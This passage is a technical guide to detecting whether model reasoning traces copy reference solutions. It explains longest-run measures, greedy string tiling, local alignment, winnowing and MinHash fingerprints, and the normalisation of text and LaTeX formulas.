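The chance length is therefore only a lower limit. A run of about that length is no evidence of copying, and a longer one isn't proof until the auditor knows how long runs are in blind traces for similar problems.

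### Tokens or a share of the solution?

Some studies report the longest run as a number of tokens and others as a share of the reference text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used a share for a preliminary check on whether a model had continued a book's opening correctly. The longest run had to cover at least 60% of the expected continuation, which was usually no more than a couple of sentences.

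Measuring the longest shared passage as a share of the reference text works well when the texts are all short and of similar length, but badly when their lengths vary. At p = 0.05, the chance length against a 20,000-token trace is 4.6 tokens (9%) for a 50-token solution and 6.1 tokens (0.1%) for a 5,000-token one. A 10% cutoff would therefore flag a five-token run in the short solution, which is about the chance length, and miss a copied passage of 400 tokens in the long one.

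So the number of tokens is the better guide to whether a run arose by chance, while the share measures how much of the solution the run covers. Both are needed for a one-line hint, because a trace may contain all five words of a five-word hint, for a share of 100%, simply because the hint is a common phrase.

### What a single maximum hides

Suppose a 200-word solution has ten steps and a trace copies 12 words from each. The trace contains 60% of the solution, but its longest shared run is only 12 words. A trace that copies only one 15-word sentence would rank above it. A single edit in the middle of a copied passage also cuts the longest run by about half.

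Adding up all the runs instead of taking only the longest brings back the problem of short accidental matches. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises a measure of book memorisation that counts matches of only five words, such as "two cups on the table", and pools them across many outputs. In 24 of 243 combinations of book and model, the measure put memorisation at 20–51% of the book, although no single output contained a run of more than 20 words from the passage in question.

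A useful total therefore needs a minimum length for each run, and some way to keep an edited passage from falling below it.

### Merging runs on either side of an edit

Ahmed and colleagues needed such a total to measure how much of a book a model had reproduced nearly word for word. They began with the longest shared run, then searched the text to its left and right for the next longest, and so on. Python's standard library does this with a tool called SequenceMatcher. (By default it treats very frequent tokens specially when the second text has 200 tokens or more, which can make it miss the longest run, so an auditor should turn that setting off.)

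The next step joins neighbouring runs if the gap between them is small in both texts and of similar size. Ahmed and colleagues did this twice, and discarded short blocks after each pass:

| Pass | Largest gap in either text | Largest difference between the gaps | Shortest block kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 words | 1 word | 20 words |
| Second | 10 words | 3 words | 100 words |

Only matching words count towards a block's length, so the gaps don't inflate it. The final score is the number of words in the remaining blocks divided by the number of words in the book. For the first Harry Potter book, scores ranged from 4.0% to 95.8% across the four models tested.

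In the edited line from the running example, the first pass joins four runs: "is", "product of two consecutive integers,", "always even, so it is divisible by" and "when `$3$` divides `$n$` or `$n+1$`." The longest run has seven words, and together the four have 19, one short of the 20-word minimum. The word "Since" also matches, but the extra spaces in the edited formula make the gap after it too large. Without those spaces, the block would include "Since" and the formula and reach 21 words.

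The second minimum is unsuitable here because the whole solution has only 41 words. Ahmed and colleagues didn't know what was in the models' training data, so they wanted passages long enough that memorisation was by far the most plausible explanation. An auditor who knows that the solution was in the prompt can accept shorter blocks.

Another common way to tolerate edits is to set a limit on edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that some passages the model had clearly memorised exceeded a limit of five because of differences in punctuation and formatting, and so were missed. The edited line has the same problem, since five of the ten word edits between it and the solution's first sentence come from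 the spaces in the formula.

Allowing edits also lengthens accidental matches, though not by much. With m = 500, n = 20,000 and p = 0.05, the formula from Arratia and colleagues gives an expected longest run of 6.6 tokens if one mismatch is allowed, up from 5.1. *The Erdős-Rényi Strong Law for Pattern Matching* (Arratia and Waterman, 1989) covers the case where a fixed proportion of tokens may differ. If that proportion is one in five, the longest accidental match for these texts would be about 8 tokens.

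### When the copied steps are out of order

SequenceMatcher finds only runs that come in the same order in both texts. Suppose a trace copies the solution's second sentence first, to state the answer, and then copies the first sentence as the explanation. SequenceMatcher matches the 26-word first sentence. The other 15 words come after it in the solution but before it in the trace, so SequenceMatcher never compares them. It reports a match for 63% of the solution, even though the trace contains all of it.

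Greedy string tiling removes this restriction. Wise, in *YAP3*, developed an efficient version of it after noticing that students who copied programs shuffled parts whose order didn't matter. The method works as follows:

1. Find the longest run that both texts share, using only tokens that no earlier match has used.
2. Mark its tokens as used in both texts. The marked run is now a "tile".
3. Repeat until no remaining run reaches the minimum length.

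For the shuffled trace, the first tile is the 26-word sentence and the second is the 15-word one, so the tiles cover the entire solution. For the edited line, with a minimum tile length of five words, the tiles are seven, six and five words long and cover 44% of it.

The choice of minimum length matters as much here as the choice of n does for n-grams. JPlag, a plagiarism checker for programs, uses a default of nine tokens, which would leave the edited line with no tiles. But JPlag's tokens stand for parts of a program, such as the start of a loop, rather than words, and they ignore variable names. Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen's *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag* reports that, with these tokens, JPlag reliably detected more than 90% of 77 plagiarised programs, many written by volunteers trying to deceive it.

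JPlag's similarity score is twice the number of tokens in the tiles, divided by the combined length of the two texts. For a long trace, an auditor should instead divide the number of tokens in the tiles by the length of the solution, as containment does with n-grams. Tiling's worst-case running time grows with the cube of the combined length, but Prechelt and colleagues found that looking up short runs by their hashes makes tiling much faster in practice.

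### Local alignment

Merging relies on fixed limits, so a gap of two words may be fine while a gap of three ends the block. Local alignment, also known as the Smith-Waterman algorithm, weighs gaps against matches instead. It adds points for each matching token, subtracts points for each mismatch or gap, and finds the pair of passages with the highest total. Like the search for the longest run, it fills in a table, but each cell now holds the best score of any alignment that ends there:

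$$
H_{i,j}=\max\big(0,\; H_{i-1,j-1}+s(r_i,t_j),\; H_{i-1,j}-g,\; H_{i,j-1}-g\big).
$$

Here s is the score for pairing token r_i of the reference text with token t_j of the trace, and g is the penalty for skipping a token. The 0 lets the alignment start over wherever the score would otherwise become negative.

UC Irvine's lecture slides *Algorithms for Sequence Alignment* compare the strings TTCATA and TGCTCGTA, scoring 5 for a match, −2 for a mismatch and −6 for each skipped letter. The longest run the strings share is only two letters. The best local alignment pairs TCATA with TCGTA and scores 18, from four matches and one mismatch.

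With the same scoring, the best alignment of the edited line with the solution runs from "is" to the end of the first sentence. It has 19 matches (95 points), four mismatches (−8) and one skipped word (−6), for a total of 81. Extending it back to "Since" would add one match but subtract 26 points for the spaced-out formula, so the alignment starts at "is", as the merged block did.

The penalties must be large enough to make the average score for a random pair of tokens negative. NCBI's *The Statistics of Sequence Similarity Scores* explains that long alignments would otherwise score highly whether or not the texts were related. With the scoring above and p = 0.05, the average is −1.65. Scoring one point per match with no penalties gives the longest common subsequence, which is why that measure grows with the length of the trace. If the penalty for any mismatch or gap is larger than the highest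 score an alignment could reach, the result is the longest common substring.

NCBI also recommends a large penalty for opening a gap and a much smaller one for extending it. This seems well suited to reasoning traces, where a model may interrupt a copied passage with a remark such as "wait, let me check that" before continuing word for word. A fixed penalty of six points per word would subtract 30 points for those five words, as much as six matches add.

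Theory predicts how high a score can arise by chance for alignments without gaps, but researchers have to estimate this for alignments with gaps by comparing many unrelated sequences. An auditor can make a similar estimate by aligning solutions with blind traces for the same problems, because blind traces share the problem's vocabulary and formulas without any copying from the solution.

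## How can many traces be searched for copied passages at once?

If an auditor knows which solution a trace may have copied, an exact comparison takes a fraction of a second, and there is no reason to use a cruder method. Fingerprints are useful when an auditor has to check every trace against a large bank of solutions, or doesn't know which solution to check because the model recalled one from its training or the traces were released without their prompts.

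Comparing 100,000 traces with the 5,319 solutions in Zhang and colleagues' mathematics data would mean checking 532 million pairs, nearly all of which share no copied passage. An inverted index avoids most of these comparisons. It lists every n-gram in the solutions and where it occurs, so a program can look up each trace's n-grams and retrieve only the solutions that share at least one.

Some developers already search training data for benchmark questions this way. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open-source models, describes an index of 8-token n-grams from benchmark questions, built with a tool called decon. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the tool saves time by looking up only a sample of a document's n-grams. After a match, the tool continues through the text until the benchmark item has failed to match 11 times.

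### Rolling hashes

An index of n-grams stored as text would be bulky, so programs instead store a hash of each n-gram, which is a number calculated from it. Identical n-grams always have the same hash, and different n-grams almost never share one. In work on fingerprints, n-grams are usually called k-grams, where k is their length.

Calculating every hash from scratch means reading each token k times. A rolling hash, which Karp and Rabin introduced for searching text, avoids this. It treats a k-gram as a number with k digits in some base b, where each token has its own numerical code c:

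$$
H(c_1\dots c_k)=c_1b^{k-1}+c_2b^{k-2}+\dots+c_k .
$$

To move along by one token, the program removes the first digit, shifts the rest up and adds the new one:

$$
H(c_2\dots c_{k+1})=\big(H(c_1\dots c_k)-c_1b^{k-1}\big)\,b+c_{k+1}.
$$

Suppose the tokens have the codes 3, 1, 4 and 1, with k = 3 and b = 10. The first hash is 314. Subtracting 300, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 gives the next, 141. Each step takes the same amount of work however long the k-gram is. Real programs use a larger base and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, so that the hash always fits in its storage. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) reports that calculating 64-bit hashes from scratch made the program more than four times slower at realistic lengths such as k = 50.

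They also point out that the newest token changes only the last few digits of the hash, so two k-grams that differ only in their final token have nearly the same hash. Adding the new token before multiplying by b fixes this.

Hashes need enough bits that different 8-grams rarely share the same hash. The 5,319 solutions contain about 2.8 million 8-grams, and a 20,000-token trace contains about 20,000. With 32-bit hashes, a trace of this length would have around 13 false matches with the solutions. With 64-bit hashes, the chance of even one is about 1 in 300 million.

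### Choosing which hashes to keep

A trace has almost as many 8-gram hashes as tokens, so a million traces of 20,000 tokens would produce about 20 billion hashes, which would fill 160 GB at eight bytes each. A program can save space by keeping only some of the hashes as fingerprints, but it has to keep the same ones from a copied passage as from the original.

Keeping every fourth hash, for example, would fail. In the running example, the copied line begins with "Let me think.", which shifts the copied sentence by three words. The program would then keep different k-grams from the trace and the solution, even though the sentence is identical in both.

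Winnowing, the method that Schleimer and colleagues proposed, chooses hashes by their size instead of their position:

1. Hash every k-gram in the text, in order.
2. Slide a window of w consecutive hashes along the list, one hash at a time.
3. In each window, select the smallest hash. If there is a tie, select the rightmost of the smallest hashes.
4. Save each selected hash once, with its position.

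Their example is a line from a song, "A do run run run, a do run run". Without spaces, punctuation and capitals, it has 21 characters and 17 5-grams. Here is each 5-gram, in order, with the made-up hash that the paper gives it:

```
adoru 77   dorun 74   orunr 42   runru 17   unrun 98   nrunr 50
runru 17   unrun 98   nruna  8   runad 88   unado 67   nador 39
adoru 77   dorun 74   orunr 42   runru 17   unrun 98
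```

(In an earlier figure in the paper, both 74s appear as 72.) With w = 4 there are 14 windows, but winnowing often selects the same hash from neighbouring windows, so it stores only five. Positions are numbered from 0.

| Windows | First of these windows | Hash saved | Position | 5-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 77, 74, 42, 17 | 17 | 3 | runru |
| 4–5 | 17, 98, 50, 17 | 17 | 6 | runru |
| 6–9 | 50, 17, 98, 8 | 8 | 8 | nruna |
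| 10–12 | 88, 67, 39, 77 | 39 | 11 | nador |
| 13–14 | 77, 74, 42, 17 | 17 | 15 | runru |

Window 4 contains two 17s, and the tie rule selects the one on the right. The passage "adorunrun" occurs at both the start and the end of the song. Both copies produce the window 77, 74, 42, 17, so winnowing saves the same 5-gram from each.

### What winnowing always finds

By the same reasoning, winnowing finds every shared run of at least t = w + k − 1 tokens. A run of t tokens contains w k-grams, since t − k + 1 = w, and their hashes fill one window. That window is identical in both texts. Winnowing selects a fingerprint using only the hashes inside the window, so it saves the same one from both texts. In the song, t is 8, so winnowing is guaranteed to find the repeated nine-character passage.

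A shared run shorter than k tokens contains no complete k-gram, so winnowing doesn't report it except in the rare case that two different k-grams have the same hash. A run of at least k but fewer than t tokens may or may not produce a shared fingerprint, depending on the surrounding text.

An auditor can choose k and t, which determine the window size, w = t − k + 1. A larger k excludes more stock phrases, and a larger t saves space but lets longer copied passages go unnoticed.

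### How many fingerprints it keeps

The density of a fingerprinting method is the share of hashes it saves. To work it out for winnowing, consider two neighbouring windows, which together cover w + 1 hashes. If the smallest of these hashes is at the far left, it drops out when the window moves, and the program has to save a new one. If it is at the far right, it has just entered and is itself new. Anywhere else, it lies in both windows, and the program saves nothing. If the smallest hash is equally likely to be at any of the w + 1 positions, the density is

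$$
d=\frac{2}{w+1}.
$$

Alphabetical order would break that assumption. Groot Koerkamp explains why in *The Anti-Lexicographic SUS-Anchor* (2026) for DNA, where biologists call the same technique "minimizers". If AAAAX comes early in alphabetical order, so does the next k-gram, AAAXY, and the program may save both. Hashing puts such neighbours at unrelated places in the order.

Schleimer and colleagues also proved that no method of this type can have a density below 1.5/(w + 1) if the hashes are independent random numbers. Two windows with exactly one hash between them each supply a fingerprint. If the right-hand fingerprint is at least as far along in its window as the left-hand one is in its own, at least w hashes lie between the two. Those hashes contain a whole window, which must supply another fingerprint. This happens at least half the time, so every w + 1 hashes must contain an average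 of at least 1.5 fingerprints.

More recent methods have gone below that figure, because neighbouring k-grams overlap and their hashes don't have to be independent. *A near-tight lower bound on the density of forward sampling schemes* (Kille, Groot Koerkamp and colleagues, 2024) lists one with a density of 0.226 for w = 5 and k = 31, where winnowing's density is 0.333 and the 2003 bound is 0.25. For the w = 6 and k = 8 suggested below, their own bound puts the density at 0.214 or higher, compared with winnowing's 0.286. Even a perfect method of the kind they studied would cut the number of fingerprints by at most a quarter, which is hardly worth the extra complexity for an auditor.

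### Keeping hashes divisible by p

An older, simpler rule keeps every hash divisible by some number p, which is about one hash in p. It also treats a shared hash the same way in both texts, but it doesn't limit the distance between fingerprints. In the song, with p = 4, it would keep only the adjacent hashes 8 and 88, and nothing from either copy of the repeated passage.

To compare the two rules fairly, set p so that they keep the same share of hashes. A run of t tokens contains w hashes, and the chance that the divisibility rule keeps none of them is

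$$
\left(1-\frac{2}{w+1}\right)^{w}\approx e^{-2}\approx 13.5\%.
$$

Winnowing never misses such a run. A program can make the divisibility rule give the same guarantee by keeping every hash once a gap becomes too long, but at w = 100 it would have to keep at least 5.6% of all hashes, while winnowing keeps 2.0%.

Schleimer and colleagues tested both rules on 500,000 web pages, using k = 50 characters and w = 100. Winnowing kept 38.5 million of 1.94 billion hashes, a density of 0.019855, close to the predicted 0.019802. With these settings, it finds any shared run of at least 149 characters. The divisibility rule, with p = 50, also had about the expected density (0.019974), but it left one gap of 29,983 characters with no fingerprints. In random text, the probability of a gap that long at any given place is below 10⁻²⁶⁰.

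The gap arose because web pages contain long repetitive passages, including raw sensor readings that are mostly zeros. A string of zeros has only one distinct k-gram. If that k-gram's hash isn't divisible by 50, the rule keeps nothing from the string.

### Loops and strings of digits

Repetition causes the opposite problem for winnowing, which ends up keeping almost every hash. In a string of zeros, every hash in the window is tied for smallest, so the program selects the rightmost one. Each time the window moves by one position, a different copy is rightmost, and the program saves that one too.

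Robust winnowing changes the tie rule. If the hash selected in the previous window is still tied for smallest, the program selects it again. Otherwise it selects the rightmost of the tied hashes, as before. On a string of zeros, this lowers the density from nearly 1 to 1/w. The guarantee still holds, although the matching fingerprints may be up to w − 1 positions apart within the shared passage.

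On the web pages, the change lowered the density only from 0.019855 to 0.019829. It could matter more for reasoning traces, because a model can get stuck repeating a token or write out a long decimal such as 0.3333. Repeated digits are a problem only when the program counts characters or model tokens, because a whole decimal is a single token when words are the tokens. If a trace repeats one token 5,000 times, ordinary winnowing with k = 8 and w = 6 stores nearly 5,000 fingerprints, while robust winnowing stores about 830.

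When a loop repeats a phrase of at least w different tokens, no window contains a tie, and both versions save the same hashes on every pass. If the phrase comes from the solution, each repetition adds matches, so the auditor should count each distinct fingerprint only once.

The code in the *Winnowing* paper has at least two bugs, which are listed and corrected in the errata, so anyone writing their own version should avoid copying the code as printed.

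### Settings for reasoning traces

For a bank of solutions, k = 8 and t = 13 are sensible starting values. They give w = 6 and a density of 2/7. A 20,000-token trace has 19,993 8-grams, and winnowing keeps about 5,700 of them.

Shorter k-grams work for one trace and one solution, but accidental matches are much more likely when searching a bank of solutions. Suppose any two tokens match with probability 0.05, as in the examples for the longest shared run. A 20,000-token trace would then share about 17,500 5-grams with the 5,319 solutions by chance, but only about two 8-grams. Real mathematical writing has more accidental matches because it is full of stock phrases.

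These settings find the running example's copied line, which shares 26 words with the solution. They can't find the lightly edited line, whose longest shared run is seven words. The table shows how often they find runs of other lengths, assuming that hashes behave like random numbers and the surrounding text differs.

| Length of shared run | Winnowing only the traces | Winnowing traces and solutions |
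|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens or fewer | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 29% | 20% |
| 9 | 52% | 39% |
| 10 | 71% | 59% |
| 11 | 86% | 77% |
| 12 | 95% | 91% |
| 13 or more | 100% | 100% |

The middle column is better because the program can find a match when it has saved the k-gram only from the trace. Keeping every hash is easy for a bank of 5,319 solutions, since 2.8 million hashes take up only 22 MB. The auditor could also skip winnowing and look up every 8-gram in each trace, which would find all the runs of 8 to 12 tokens as well.

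Winnowing is more useful when the index has to be large, for example when an auditor indexes a million traces to check new solutions against them later. It would reduce the 160 GB of hashes to about 46 GB. Citron and Ginsparg (2014) used almost the same settings in *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* to search about 750,000 scientific articles for reused text. Their k was 7 words and their t was 12, so w was also 6. Winnowing reduced the number of hashes by a factor of 3.6, close to the predicted 3.5. The final index held 1.6 billion hashes for 6 billion words and fitted in 12 GB of memory. Checking a day's 500 to 1,000 new and revised articles against it took under a minute.

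A program can also use a larger window for the traces than for the solutions in the index. Every fingerprint selected with the larger window would also be selected with the smaller one, so the traces can still be matched against the index. With w = 43, a 20,000-token trace has only about 900 fingerprints, which are still enough to find every shared run of 50 tokens. An auditor could use this as a quick first pass for long copied passages.

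### From fingerprints to copied passages

MOSS, the plagiarism checker for student programs, uses robust winnowing and has been available online since 1997. It first builds an index of every document's fingerprints and their positions. It then looks up each document's fingerprints in the index, groups the matches by the other document they appear in, and ranks the document pairs by number of matches. This way, it never compares two documents that share no fingerprint.

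According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), earlier researchers used MOSS to show that language models can write functions that substantially overlap with code from their training data.

Schleimer and colleagues report that MOSS users had never reported a false match caused by two different k-grams having the same hash. They also found that each type of document has a fairly sharp minimum for k, below which obvious false positives become common. They based this on informal inspection of results, so an auditor should try several values of k on blind traces.

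MOSS excludes a teacher's starter code by fingerprinting it separately and discarding any match with it. An auditor who does the same with the problem statement should store all of the statement's hashes, because winnowing may select different k-grams near the statement's edges when the surrounding text changes.

Citron and Ginsparg also removed common phrases, defined as 7-grams used by at least four non-overlapping groups of authors, which eliminated about 4% of the hashes. Counting groups instead of articles prevented a passage from qualifying as common just because the same people kept reusing it. An auditor could similarly merge duplicate copies of solutions, then drop k-grams that appear in solutions to several unrelated problems. *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024) describes frequency-biased winnowing, which selects the rarest k-gram in each window instead of the one with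 the smallest hash. This reduces matches with the wrong source but requires data on how common each k-gram is.

Fingerprints are better at finding candidate pairs than at measuring how much a trace copied. *Local Text Reuse Detection* (Seo and Croft, 2008) tested this on pairs of news articles. A program estimated from the shared fingerprints how much of each article appeared in the other, then sorted the pairs into six categories. The settings were k = 3 words, w = 10 and p = 6. Each score below is an F1 score averaged over three categories. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

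| Fingerprints kept | Near-duplicates | Partial reuse | Average number per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| All k-grams | 0.77 | 0.74 | 316 |
| Divisible by p | 0.71 | 0.68 | 50 |
| Winnowing | 0.79 | 0.64 | 56 |

Winnowing did best on near-duplicates and worst on partial reuse, where it scored below even the divisibility rule. One likely reason is that whether it keeps a hash depends on the neighbouring text. With w = 6, winnowing keeps an isolated shared 8-gram from the solution 29% of the time, but keeps it from both texts only 20% of the time. The share of matching fingerprints therefore understates scattered copying. The divisibility rule doesn't have this bias, because it selects each hash by its value alone.

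Once fingerprints have matched a trace to a reference text, the auditor can calculate containment, token coverage or the longest shared run from the full texts. This comparison also recovers the beginning and end of each copied passage, which fingerprints often miss.

### Why MinHash misses a short solution in a long trace

MinHash, a common tool for finding duplicates in training data, also keeps the smallest hashes, but it takes them from the whole document instead of from each window. It estimates Jaccard similarity, the symmetric score that falls as a trace gets longer.

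The usual version applies many different hash functions to a document's n-grams and records the smallest result from each. For any one function, the n-gram with the smallest hash is equally likely to be any of the distinct n-grams in the two documents. The two minimums agree only if that n-gram is in both, so the probability of agreement is exactly the Jaccard similarity J. The share of functions that agree is therefore an estimate of J. With K functions, as *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) notes, its standard error is

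$$
\sqrt{\frac{J(1-J)}{K}}.
$$

To avoid comparing every pair, *SomaliWeb v1* divides 64 of these minimums into 16 bands of four and compares two documents only if they agree on an entire band, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − J⁴)¹⁶. An average-length trace that contains an entire solution from Zhang and colleagues' data has a J of about 0.11 with that solution, so this method would compare them only about 0.2% of the time. Even then, it would reject the pair because it requires a similarity of at least 0.8.

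*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar check, with the same threshold of 0.8 when one of the texts is from an evaluation. The report warns that this check, too, can miss short questions inside much longer documents.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSER*, checked whether their textbook excerpts and test questions overlapped with 2.15 million training samples. They ran a Jaccard search and a separate containment search, using word 13-grams with 128 hash functions. Neither search found a match at a threshold of 0.8. A looser search with 5-grams found two excerpts that shared 20–30% of their n-grams with training samples, but the researchers judged the shared text to be stock phrasing from the same family of textbooks.

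Their containment search estimates J, then converts it to containment using the lengths of the two texts. This conversion greatly magnifies the error when the lengths are very different. If a 526-token solution appears in full in a 4,916-token trace, the true containment is 100%, but an estimate from 128 hash functions would have a standard error of about 23 percentage points and would fall below 80% in nearly one case in five. For a 20,000-token trace, the standard error would be about 52 points.

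## Which differences in spacing, LaTeX and numbers should be ignored?

The lightly edited line in the running example differs from the solution's first sentence in five places. Three of the differences are trivial: extra spaces in the formula, missing dollar signs around the 6, and "it's" for "it is". Normalisation removes such differences by rewriting both texts with the same rules before the comparison. Here is its effect on the edited line, with words as tokens and containment measured against the whole solution:

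| Rules applied to both texts | Longest shared run | Containment, n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 words | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Delete dollar signs and spaces inside formulas | 8 words | 26% | 3% | 0% |
| Also expand "it's" to "it is" | 15 words | 39% | 24% | 10% |

With these rules, 13-word n-grams detect a copy they missed before. Deleting "a" and "the" as well would extend the longest run to 18 words, leaving "precisely" for "exactly" as the only difference.

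Too little normalisation hides copies, but every normalisation rule also treats some texts with different meanings as equal. *A Survey on Information Retrieval, Text Categorization, and Web Crawling* (2012) gives the example of a search engine that deletes full stops inside words, so that "U.S.A" matches "USA". A search for a company named C.A.T then returns every document about cats. Mathematics has many more such cases, because one character can change what a formula means.

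### Rules for prose

Each of the usual rules helps with prose and can damage a formula:

| Rule | Helpful change | Harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode form NFKC | `６` → `6` | `n²+n` → `n2+n` |
| Lower case | `Since` → `since` | `A=a^2` → `a=a^2` |
| Delete spaces | `n + 1` → `n+1` | `3 5 7` → `357` |
| Delete punctuation | `integers,` → `integers` | `x<3` → `x3` |
| Delete Markdown | `**Answer:** 66` → `Answer: 66` | `2**3+3**2` → `23+32` |
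| Delete stop words | `is a product of` → `product` | `n or n+1` → `n n+1` |

Unicode often has several ways to encode text that looks the same, such as "é", which can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The standard form NFC combines the letter and accent into one character and changes little else. *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (Alsubhi, Alhusayni and colleagues, 2026) used NFC to compare transcriptions of page images. NFKC also replaces special characters with plain ones, which is useful for full-width digits but turns 2½ into 21⁄2. If an auditor wants NFKC, the program should first rewrite ² as `^2`. Neither form turns a true minus sign into a hyphen or a curly apostrophe into a straight one, so those need separate rules.

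Lower-casing is safe for prose but not for variables. In `A=a^2`, `A` might be the area of a square and `a` the length of its side. LaTeX commands are also case-sensitive, since `\Delta` and `\delta` produce different symbols.

Replacing every run of spaces, tabs and line breaks with one space is nearly harmless. It doesn't remove LaTeX's own line break, `\\`, which still interrupts a match when only one text contains it. *WinoWhat* (2025) handled such differences with a model instead of a rule when it searched two training corpora for 1,267 test sentences. For each sentence, it found the longest n-gram that occurred in a corpus, extracted 100 tokens around each occurrence, and asked OpenAI's o1 model whether the full sentence was there. That works for a short list of candidates, but a model call for every possible match would be expensive in a large search.

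Models use Markdown to format headings, tables and bold text. Alsubhi and colleagues deleted heading marks, the vertical bars in tables and the double asterisks around bold text, but kept single asterisks so that `3*4` would stay intact. They designed these rules for scanned pages. In a reasoning trace, a double asterisk may mean "to the power of" in Python code, and a vertical bar may mean "divides" in a formula. A program should therefore find the code and formulas first and delete Markdown only outside them.

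Lists of stop words (common words such as "the" and "of") often include "or", "and" and "not". Without "or" and "and", the solution's correct statement that 3 divides n or n+1 matches the false statement that 3 divides n and n+1. Most lists also include "a", which may be a variable in mathematics.

*How Does A Text Preprocessing Pipeline Affect Ontology Matching?* (2024) tested these steps on a related task, pairing terms from two structured vocabularies. Splitting text into tokens and basic normalisation raised precision and F1. Deleting stop words and reducing words to their stems raised recall slightly but lowered precision and F1. Term names are short, so a deleted word probably matters more there than in a long passage. A gentler option is to keep stop words and give common n-grams less weight, as the decon tool described in *Olmo 3* does.

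The order of the rules matters too. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practical course, has students build a text cleaner that can delete stop words either before or after normalisation. If deletion comes first, a lower-case stop-word list misses "Since" at the start of a sentence. Deleting apostrophes before expanding contractions turns "it's" into "its", which no longer matches "it is".

### What punctuation removal does to a formula

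The textbook *Deep Learning and Machine Learning* (2024) gives the usual line of Python for removing punctuation. It deletes every character that isn't a letter, a digit, an underscore or whitespace. Here is what it does to some formulas:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| `n^2+n=n(n+1)` | `n2nnn1` |
| `n^2-n=n(n-1)` | `n2nnn1` |
| `\frac{1}{23}` | `frac123` |
| `\frac{12}{3}` | `frac123` |
| `-3` | `3` |
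| `33+33=66` | `333366` |

The program would treat the first two formulas as identical, although they are different factorisations. It would also treat the next two as identical, although they equal 1/23 and 4. Replacing punctuation with spaces distinguishes the two fractions but not the factorisations, which both become `n 2 n n n 1`.

*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), a paper on models that write proofs in the formal language Lean, strips punctuation from problem statements before looking for exact matches between training problems and benchmarks. A false match there removes only one training problem, but in an audit of reasoning traces it could count as evidence that a model copied.

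Separating formulas from prose and giving each its own rules avoids this damage. Alsubhi and colleagues identified formulas by looking for dollar signs, other LaTeX delimiters and environments such as `equation`. If a page had none, they treated any line with a LaTeX command, a mathematical symbol, `^` or `_` as a formula. That fallback is too broad for reasoning traces, where one line is often a whole paragraph with a single formula in it.

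### An ordered list of LaTeX rules

LaTeX has many ways to write the same formula. Alsubhi and colleagues applied these rules in order:

1. Delete dollar signs.
2. Replace function names inside font commands with the standard command, so that `\mathrm{s i n}` becomes `\sin`.
3. Delete commands for size and layout, such as `\left`, `\right`, `\big` and `\displaystyle`.
4. Delete spacing commands, such as `\,`.
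5. Delete the remaining font commands but keep their contents, so that `\text{if}` becomes `if`.
6. Replace each alias with one standard command. For example, `\dfrac` and `\tfrac` become `\frac`, and `\le` becomes `\leq`.

They then split the formula into tokens, ignoring spaces. Each command, letter, digit, brace or other symbol is one token. The program deletes braces around a single token because they don't change the formula.

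Here are three ways to write the factorisation from the running example. Only the rules that change something have a row.

| Step | First spelling | Second spelling | Third spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `$n^2+n=n(n+1)$` | `$n^{2}+n = n\left(n+1\right)$` | `$\displaystyle n^2+n\,=\,n\,(n+1)$` |
| Rule 1 | `n^2+n=n(n+1)` | `n^{2}+n = n\left(n+1\right)` | `\displaystyle n^2+n\,=\,n\,(n+1)` |
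| Rule 3 | `n^2+n=n(n+1)` | `n^{2}+n = n(n+1)` | `n^2+n\,=\,n\,(n+1)` |
| Rule 4 | `n^2+n=n(n+1)` | `n^{2}+n = n(n+1)` | `n^2+n=n(n+1)` |
| Tokens | `n ^ 2 + n = n ( n + 1 )` | `n ^ 2 + n = n ( n + 1 )` | `n ^ 2 + n = n ( n + 1 )` |

All three become the same 12 tokens. Aliases matter for fractions because they let `\frac{2}{x}` and `\dfrac 2x` both become the three tokens `\frac`, `2` and `x`.

Rule 2 has to come before rule 5. Otherwise `\mathrm{sin}` would lose its font command and become three separate letters, which wouldn't match `\sin`. The program also has to match whole command names. With a plain search-and-replace, deleting `\left` would turn `\leftarrow` into `arrow`, and replacing `\le` with `\leq` would turn `\left` into `\leqft`.

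The program should not delete all braces, because `\frac{1}{23}` and `\frac{12}{3}` would again be the same. It should also keep bold type, so that a vector `\mathbf{x}` does not match an ordinary number `x`.

### Renamed variables, reordered terms and formulas in words

These rules handle different spellings of the same formula, but they don't help when the symbols themselves change:

| Version of the factorisation | Longest run shared with the original |
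|---|---|
| `n^2+n=n(n+1)` | 12 tokens |
| `n+n^2=(n+1)n` | 5 tokens |
| `k^2+k=k(k+1)` | 3 tokens |
| "n squared plus n is n times one more than n" | 1 token |

Renaming is easiest to undo in a formal language. A Lean statement declares its variables, so a program can rename them consistently, as *Pythagoras-Prover* does. In ordinary mathematical writing, the program first has to work out which letters are variables. It could then number them in order of appearance within each formula, which would make the n and k versions identical but would also make n−k and k−n identical.

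Parsing can match formulas that differ only in the order of their terms. A program turns each formula into a tree, with an operation at each branching point and numbers or variables at the ends. Written as text, the tree for `n^2+n` is `sum(power(n,2), n)`, and the tree for `n+n^2` is `sum(n, power(n,2))`. The order of terms in a sum doesn't matter, so the program can sort them, which makes the two trees identical. It can also sort the factors of a product and the two sides of an equation.

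Normalisation should stop there. If a computer algebra system also multiplied out `n(n+1)`, both sides of the factorisation would become n²+n, and the step the auditor is looking for would disappear.

Parsing also requires guesses that token rules don't. The formula alone doesn't show whether `n(n+1)` means n times n+1 or a function n applied to n+1. Unfinished or incorrect LaTeX, which is common in traces, may not parse. *LightOnOCR* (2026), a paper on a model that transcribes documents, checks its training formulas for compatibility with KaTeX, a library that displays LaTeX on web pages. An auditor could use a similar check to decide which formulas to parse and which to compare as tokens.

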